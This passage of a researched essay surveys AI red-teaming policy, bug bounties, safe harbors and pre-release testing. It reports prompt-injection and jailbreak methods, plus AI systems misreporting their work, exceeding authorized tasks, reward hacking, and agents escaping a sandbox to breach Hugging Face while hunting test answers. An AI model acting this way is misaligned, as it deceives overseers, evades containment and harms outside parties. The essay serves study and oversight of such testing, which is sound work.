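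Companies would have to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, they would report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had done no such testing would have no results to report during that time, so the order could more easily inform the government about existing red-teaming than make a reluctant company start.

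President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order.

### Europe's law and its optional code

The clearest legal duty is in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to affect the whole EU market or society, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

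Companies can meet the duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show compliance in another way. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. CSET called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

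Companies that sign the code accept more specific duties than the law contains. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on it, they commit to state-of-the-art evaluations such as benchmarks, red-teaming and "human uplift" studies, which test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they show the model is "similarly safe" to one whose safety they have already established.

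A company can still have a good deal of control over "independent" testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement that appears to be Google DeepMind's, because the description uses that company's term "Critical Capability Levels". Outside testers choose their own methods, including red-teaming, and the company doesn't log their prompts unless they agree to share them. But company staff rate how serious the findings are and write the reports.

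### Voluntary testing in the United States

NIST has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements don't provide for publishing test results and don't include every leading developer. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise tests models that companies choose to give it.

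In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. It was ready to sign in late May, but Trump delayed after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land (2026). The industry was therefore pressing the government too. The order mainly concerns hacking, and the Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to security.

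The government then kept the details of the review private, even from the smaller developers who had to decide whether to take part. Companies that let anyone download their models told Fortune (2026) that they didn't know whether they could submit those models, and some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" competitors. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to release the framework. Until he does, outsiders can't tell how much of the review is red-teaming and how much is a test of the models' hacking skill.

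Submitting a model under the order is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows the government may step in has a stronger reason to submit its next model than the order alone would give it.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length,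 and none mentions red-teaming. The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which may or may not involve attacking the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method.

| Step | Date | Binding on developers? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | No | Internal and external red-teaming of the most powerful new models, with published results |
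| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Only through rules that the Commerce Department was to impose | Reports of red-teaming results to the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Yes | Documented "adversarial testing" |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | No, but it is one way to comply with Article 55 | Red-teaming and other evaluations, with outside evaluators |
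| NIST agreements | Before June 2026 | No company had to sign | Access to models before and after release |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight |

California also has a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which mostly concerns what large developers must publish about their safety measures.

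### Who came first?

The White House commitments appear to be the first time a government asked these companies to red-team their models. By then, Anthropic's crowdworkers had started 20 months earlier, and 17 months had passed since OpenAI brought in outside testers for DALL-E 2 and DeepMind published its paper on automated red-teaming. So no government demand can have started the practice at any of the three.

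The companies had also covered much of the White House's list of testing subjects before officials wrote it. OpenAI was recruiting specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear risks and in cybersecurity by August 2022, and Anthropic began its biology tests around January 2023. Trump's 2026 order concentrated on hacking, but OpenAI had already described targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.5 that April. By then the models had become much better at hacking, which probably alarmed the companies and the government at about the same time.

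This test can miss pressure that came before any formal demand. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before Anthropic's crowdworkers began, so a company could reasonably expect some regulation. Anthropic was thinking about policymakers early on. Its two-page policy memo of September 2022, on the work of Ganguli and colleagues, urged developers to red-team regularly to reduce harms "before they arise in public settings". The memo gave the address of Anthropic's policy staff as its contact.

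Fear of public embarrassment could also have pushed the labs without any official demand. This explanation fits OpenAI best, because DALL-E 2 was about to reach users when the outside testers began. It fits Anthropic and DeepMind less well, since neither had a chatbot on the market that could embarrass it. They may have expected to sell one later, but their papers present the work as research into making models safer. The evidence that they were trying to prevent future embarrassment is mostly that doing so would have been sensible.

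### Did the rules copy the laboratories?

The same Anthropic memo is good evidence for a different view, in which the influence ran from the companies to the government. It complained that nobody had shared norms or technical standards for red-teaming. Thirteen months later, Biden's order told NIST to write guidelines. In June 2024, while NIST was still working on them, Anthropic asked policymakers to:

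- fund NIST to develop standards for red-teaming
- fund government bodies and nonprofits that could red-team models alongside their developers
- support a market for professional red-teaming, with certified testers
- encourage companies to let approved outsiders test their models
- encourage companies to tie red-teaming to rules on when they may continue developing or releasing models

Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy as the example of the last point, so it was asking the government to encourage its competitors to do something Anthropic already did.

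Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI describe the same direction of influence, writing that NIST's work drew partly on methods that "labs like OpenAI" had developed. They have an interest in presenting OpenAI as the example everyone else followed, but the claim is plausible because few people outside the companies had experience of red-teaming a large model. They also quote the definition of red-teaming from Biden's order, so a term that was already common in the companies entered federal policy and came back to them with official approval.

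More recent rules have similarly mixed origins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a developer's safety policy, combines the EU code, California's law and features common to the companies' own policies, which is easier when the three overlap. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week as Trump's order. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders that week and that two members of Congress were circulating a draft bill.

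A rule that copies what the leading companies do can still put pressure on them. It can apply to competitors that had never red-teamed a model, and it makes the practice harder to abandon. In 2024 Anthropic recommended tying red-teaming to conditions for further development, but in 2026 it weakened that link in its own policy, and nobody could stop it because the policy was voluntary.

### Starting, widening, keeping and publishing

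Governments had the most visible effect on who does the testing. OpenAI had used outside experts since 2022, but it had chosen and paid them itself. The British and American governments then created institutes that have tested OpenAI's recent systems, with access that depends on the companies' agreement. These institutes have found problems that the companies had missed, as the US institute did with ChatGPT agent.

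It is harder to say whether governments helped to keep red-teaming going. After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with more than 400 outsiders, far more than had tested GPT-4, which suggests that the order wasn't the main reason for red-teaming. Some official pressure remained, though. The White House commitments of 2023 were the companies' own promises, so the revocation didn't cancel them, and the EU's duty to carry out adversarial testing took effect in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. Customers were also a reason to continue, since a company that sells an assistant with access to email has to worry about prompt injection whatever the law requires.

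Official requests seem to have had the most effect on publication, but publication is also where voluntary requests have been least reliable. OpenAI published a document on DALL-E 2's risks in 2022 without any government asking for it. Anthropic published an account of its biology tests five days after the White House commitments, which may have influenced the timing.

Google drew criticism for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, but the promises it had made in Washington and Seoul carried no legal penalty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires developers to document their adversarial testing, but that documentation can satisfy a regulator without being public.

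## What did the labs take from the security industry?

Companies have long paid people to break into their computers, and the security industry has standard ways of doing it. In a penetration test, the people hired try to get into an agreed set of systems within an agreed time and report how they did it. A red team imitates a particular attacker, often over a longer period and without warning most of the client's staff. Some large companies have a permanent red team of their own employees, who move from one product to the next.

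Suppose a tester discovers that changing one digit in a web address shows her another customer's invoice. She writes down the steps and rates the fault's severity by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. A programmer adds the missing check, and the tester repeats the steps to confirm they no longer work. If an outsider finds the fault first, the company's vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what he may test and where to report it. A company with a bug bounty also pays him, and pays more for a more severe fault. Under coordinated disclosure, he keeps the details secret while the company fixes the fault and can publish them afterward. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual wait.

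### A proposal from 2020

In April 2020, nineteen months before Anthropic's crowdworkers started, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers copy parts of this routine so that outsiders could check their claims about the safety of their systems. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and has 59 authors, ten affiliated with OpenAI, five with Google, and most of the rest with universities and policy institutes. Authors didn't have to agree with every recommendation. Two of those from OpenAI, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, later worked on Anthropic's crowdworker experiments.

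One proposal was to run red-team exercises. Brundage and colleagues thought that people who had not built a system could more easily think like its attackers, but that few AI developers knew much about threat modeling or attacks on machine learning. They suggested a shared community of red-teamers from different organizations, which would spread the cost and help smaller developers, but recognized that companies would hesitate to show each other their secrets. The companies have since shared much less than Brundage and colleagues proposed. The Frontier Model Forum published a common definition of red-teaming and a set of case studies, but each company ran its own program.

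The other proposal was to pay outsiders who report bias or safety problems. At the time, outsiders had little reason to look for such problems and no formal way to report them, so many took their complaints to social media or the press. The paper warned that a badly specified bounty could draw people into the wrong work, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give much assurance. It also called the analogy with software flaws imperfect. It suggested that a developer might sometimes pay for a report of a fault it had no ready way to fix, because users would still benefit from knowing about it.

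Other organizations tried bounties before the three labs did on any scale. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists programs from Twitter, the US Defense Department and others. OpenAI didn't open a safety bounty to the public until 2026, and it doesn't normally pay for faults that have no clear fix.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, is an example of red-teaming built by a security department. It grew out of the company's existing red teams and predates all three laboratories' programs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work changed. At first it looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that would fool older machine learning models. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security, but a growing share of its later operations looked for harmful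 content. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

The team records each attack under five headings:

- the system under test
- the actor, meaning the kind of person the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, matched where possible to public catalogs of attacks on computer networks and AI systems
- the weakness that made the attack possible
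- the impact

For an assistant that summarizes email, the actor might be a scammer who hides an instruction in a message. The weakness is that the model treats text in the email as instructions to follow, and the impact is that the user clicks a malicious link. Microsoft also kept the security industry's division of labor, in which the red team finds the problem and the product team fixes it.

But Microsoft's team had to change the method. A security red team imitates attackers, while Microsoft's testers may also imitate ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. In one operation, they played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot answered. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it.

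Security experience seems to have helped most with attacks on whole products. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a program to run those functions, and used the program to extract private data. Testing only the model would have missed most of this. The team also found that simple methods often worked as well as elaborate ones. For example, a model that refused a written request for illegal content often complied when the testers put the same words on an image.

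*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues from cases like these that AI red-teaming should count as a branch of security red-teaming. Security teams would learn about models, and AI teams would test the software around them. This approach suits a product connected to email or a database, but it would help less with a chatbot's medical advice, where the main difficulty is knowing whether the advice is bad.

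### What the three laboratories kept

Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, red-teaming often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as a model's output, as it does in cybersecurity. But the case studies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the same publication mostly concern what a model writes. Only Microsoft's follows a finished application through weeks of attacks.

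Of the labs' red-teaming practices, OpenAI's campaigns most resemble a penetration test. OpenAI hires outsiders, agrees on a scope and collects reports with severity ratings, but many of the testers are chemists or lawyers who have never attacked a computer. Google has a standing red team that came from its security department, and OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is a looser version of such a team.

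Coordinated disclosure has been harder to copy. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy is close to the security industry's, in that the company supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy covers flaws in information systems. For national security risks, Anthropic said in 2023 that it was setting up a way for laboratories to warn one another and others who needed to know. Publishing a biological weapons jailbreak after 90 days would make little sense if the same prompt might still work on other models.

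### DEF CON 31

DEF CON, a hacker convention where the security community meets, hosted the first large public test of the laboratories' models in August 2023. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event, and the White House supported it. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform built by Scale AI. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Many of the participants were not hackers. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

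The format was capture the flag, a common contest at security conferences in which players earn points for solving set problems. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, with a graphics card as the prize. Tasks such as extracting a hidden credit card number suited this format because the model either revealed the number or didn't. Others asked contestants to get a model to claim a qualification, such as being a licensed therapist, and someone had to judge whether the reply counted.

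The organizers counted about 165,000 messages, or roughly 74 per person. At that rate, someone who tried all 21 tasks could spend only three or four messages on each, so the event was better at showing how easily a beginner could break a model than at finding deep faults. CyberScoop concluded that the exercise exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards and that building a red-teaming industry for AI would be hard. The organizers' later report covered misinformation, privacy and harm to society, and ITPro Today notes that it didn't claim to settle how common such failures are.

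The 2024 DEF CON event was closer to professional security work. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), contestants all tested a single model with the same open-source software and practiced reporting its flaws instead of collecting one-off prompts. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* adds that a flaw counted only if the model card hadn't already covered it. The model card therefore worked like a software specification, and a flaw was a departure from what the developer had documented.

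### The bounties in 2026

OpenAI now runs three bounty programs, and their terms differ in ways that matter for the comparison with software.

| OpenAI program | What it pays for | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Independent researchers |
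| Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that passes a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

The security figures date from November 2026, when OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges on average. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw normally earns at most $30,000 before bonuses, and that the $100,000 is for exceptional cases. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets someone take over an account with one click, whose reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. These amounts illustrate the new rates and are not payments OpenAI has made. A report that reliably demonstrates the flaw earns a 15% bonus.

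OpenAI (2026) started the Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that can cause harm without being security vulnerabilities. The main example is a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The hijacking must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so is getting the model to be rude or to repeat information that any search engine would find. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must also describe a problem that OpenAI can fix through clear steps. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500, for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

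OpenAI rewards jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon through its Bio Bounty. In July 2026 it made the bounty a continuing program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A tester can therefore earn more than six times as much for a universal jailbreak in biology as for hijacking an agent, but only if OpenAI has approved the tester and the tester has agreed to keep the work confidential. OpenAI has adopted the security industry's practice of paying for findings, but not its practice of eventually publishing them.

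In 2024 Longpre and colleagues also found that Google had a bug bounty, though their paper is inconsistent about whether Anthropic had one. Google paid $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline, but that total doesn't show how much was for faults in AI models. The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic also invited 405 testers to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a program more like OpenAI's Bio Bounty than an ordinary security program because the company chose who could take part.

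The order of events suggests that OpenAI added bounties to its existing red-teaming. The company had been inviting experts to red-team for about four years before it offered the public money for finding safety faults, and by then it was selling agents that an outsider could hijack. An agent that can be hijacked into forwarding someone's email has the kind of AI fault that most resembles an ordinary security flaw.

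### Can a developer patch a model?

Two of Microsoft's operations show the difference between a software flaw and a model's fault. In the first, the testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could make the service reveal information about Microsoft's internal network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, so the same file would no longer work.

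In the second operation, the testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts that didn't mention gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss, generated 50 images for each and labeled them by hand. Any bias would appear in the proportions across the images rather than in a single picture, so someone has to decide what the proportions should be, and there is no line of code to correct.

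Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt produces a reply that seems harmful, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or what else might work. Testers also need a detailed policy to judge whether the reply was harmful. A conventional vulnerability, by contrast, is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity.

OpenAI's 50% rule deals with the first of these problems by excluding the difficult cases. A prompt injection that works one time in twenty is far too unreliable to earn a reward. Yet an attacker who sends it in twenty emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The rule is sensible for people who have to confirm reports, but it leaves out faults that a patient criminal could use.

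Checking a repair is difficult for the same reason. If a fault still occurs in 3% of attempts after retraining, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 5% chance of never seeing it (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those attempts also test only the old attack. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the attacks that Google DeepMind had developed against Gemini 2.0, but new ones often worked. Faults can also return in the next product, as visual synonyms did in DALL-E 3.

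Defenders of the analogy can reply that ordinary software is never finished either. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that security teams try to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth, because they don't expect to build an unbreakable system. The same goal makes sense for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They hope that engineers will largely bring prompt injection under control, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory error that let attackers run their own code on many computers in the early 2000s.

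The reply is convincing about the goal but less so about the forecast. Engineers knew what caused a buffer overflow and could build protection into programming tools and processors, but Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves say developers have little insight into why a particular prompt works on a large model.

Severity is a matter of judgment in security too, but people agree much more about whether a stranger should be able to read your invoices than about whether a joke is hateful. The labs have mostly offered public rewards where the harm is easy to recognize, and they still rely on hired experts and their own policy staff for the rest.

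### Legal protection for outside testers

Companies usually promise not to sue security researchers who follow their disclosure policies, a protection known as a safe harbor. In 2022 the US Justice Department also announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. People who test chatbots for hate speech or dangerous advice have had much less protection. Longpre and colleagues point out that the labs' terms of service forbade most of what such testing requires, including jailbreaking, and let the companies close the testers' accounts.

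"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work lost his account repeatedly, without warning, and soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Lawsuits are a more remote danger, but OpenAI had accused The New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested OpenAI's models for a copyright case. The evidence that fear kept researchers from working is weaker. It comes from conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether.

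"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", by Shayne Longpre and 22 other researchers and lawyers, asks companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend such a person's account, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. Criminals could claim to be researchers, but the paper argues that this would not protect anyone who misuses the model's answers, because the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterward. This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block an account. For suspensions, the paper proposes that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

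The promises can cover only claims by the company itself, so a tester who deliberately generates certain illegal images could still face prosecution.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper found the scope unclear. According to the paper, Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise much weaker protection for someone whose findings embarrass the company. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

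In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and agree to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment, and HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted the safe harbor.

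## Does red-teaming before release find the serious problems and change what is released?

Legal protection for outside testers matters most if the companies' own tests miss serious faults, as critics have long suspected. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* says that since ChatGPT's launch, developers have presented red-teaming as proof that they act responsibly, and regulators have relied on it to prevent harm.

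### "Security theater"

In early 2024 Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become "security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They objected to companies and officials offering it as the answer to every worry about AI, but they didn't dismiss the practice. In all six exercises they compared, red-teaming turned up harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

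Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers instead proposed fixes, some of which were only ideas. When the model was already public, they often gave no details, so outsiders had trouble telling whether a fix was good enough. Only three of the six developers or organizers published examples of what the testers had found, and none published the full cost.

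The finding about releases rests on only three cases, Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are too few to show that testing never stops a release. The others don't count because Gopher was a research model, Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked models that the company wasn't yet selling, and the contestants at DEF CON attacked models that people could already use. Feffer and colleagues do give a good reason to expect that testing rarely stops a release. A company's own testers have an interest in the launch and may never recommend blocking it, while outsiders might recommend it but can't enforce it.

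The companies concede part of this. Their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote that the definition of red-teaming was unclear, and Anthropic said in 2024 that developers' methods differed too much for fair comparison. The companies defend secrecy by arguing that publishing attacks helps attackers. Feffer and colleagues accept that reason for the attacks themselves, but it doesn't explain withholding the cost of an exercise or the list of untested risks.

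Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the harm they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private information. The team thought researchers were putting too much effort into the contested harms. The companies' tests have since shifted toward the harms that nearly everyone rejects. The outside testers of GPT-5, for example, concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons.

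Researchers at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, have asked who does the testing and for whose benefit. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes red-teaming as a search for ways a system doesn't work as intended. Before anyone can test a commercial chatbot this way, the company must decide what it is intended to do.

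*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It asks of the public's role, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" The companies have responded mainly by recruiting more widely. OpenAI opened its network of testers to anthropologists and to people with no experience of AI. Anthropic went further in one respect by letting its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, but they had no say in what the company did about it.

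According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Data & Society, the same study found that red-teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development. Public events usually come too late for that, but the foundation also sees them as a useful way for people to learn the limits of AI tools.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people involved in the work, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Other outlets repeated the report, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" in that title came from a current tester.

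Less time doesn't necessarily mean less testing, because a program can make more attempts in a day than a group of people can in months. OpenAI used more than 400 outside testers for GPT-5, which it released four months later. That many people can do a lot of work in a week, so the number is a better response to a complaint about too few testers than to one about too little time. Time still matters, because testers can improve with practice, as Facebook's crowdworkers did, and a company that learns of a fault two days before launch has little chance to retrain the model.

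The problem had not gone away by September 2026, when Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Two competitors test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on August 27. The companies switched off some of the safeguards around the models, as developers often do in such tests, so the results mostly reflect how the models were trained.

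Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's side of the work in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested whether models would flatter users, help with misuse or try to preserve themselves, and whether they could undermine safety tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models.

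| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and invented more |
| Avoiding deceptive scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

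The comparisons are rough. One of the tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that human red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's models. OpenAI replayed these prompts to Claude, which gave Claude an advantage because nobody had searched for its own weak points. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automated grader.

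By reading the replies, OpenAI learned things that the scores didn't show. In one conversation, Opus 4 identified a request as an attempt to extract a secret password, explained why it would not cooperate, and included the password in the explanation.

It is hard to trace any product change to the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities, and that GPT-5, released earlier in August, had already improved on flattery and misuse. The confirmation was useful, as were some unusual scenarios that OpenAI hadn't focused on. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so no release depended on the result.

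Government institutes sometimes see models earlier. The British and American institutes have found ways around OpenAI's safeguards, and the British one found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the institutes can test only what companies give them. In September 2026 the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

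### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

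Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks. That persistence was an improvement, but it may have made unauthorized actions more likely, and OpenAI had to weigh the benefit against that risk.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample to the pattern that Feffer and colleagues found, since the company tested the model, disliked the results and held it back. But the evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify them. They sound more like tests of how the model behaves on ordinary work than an attacker's attempts to break it, so the decision is stronger evidence for testing in general than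 for red-teaming in the strict sense.

OpenAI had also spent the summer dealing with agents that ignored their limits, so it is impossible to know whether the same scores would have stopped a release a year earlier. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it still had a flagship model when it gave up the upgrade.

Tests can also change a model long before a release decision. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. The model had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. It later restricted access to the finished model because of its ability to hack computer systems.

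### When the test did the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking capabilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet, and looked for the answers to their test.

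The test had encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the break-in were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

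Staff had several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test needn't stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected software, which also erased the board, and restarted the tests without understanding what the board had been for.

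The agents entered Hugging Face's systems about a week later. OpenAI didn't connect its tests to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered these tests.

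Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, which is very little time for an incident on this scale.

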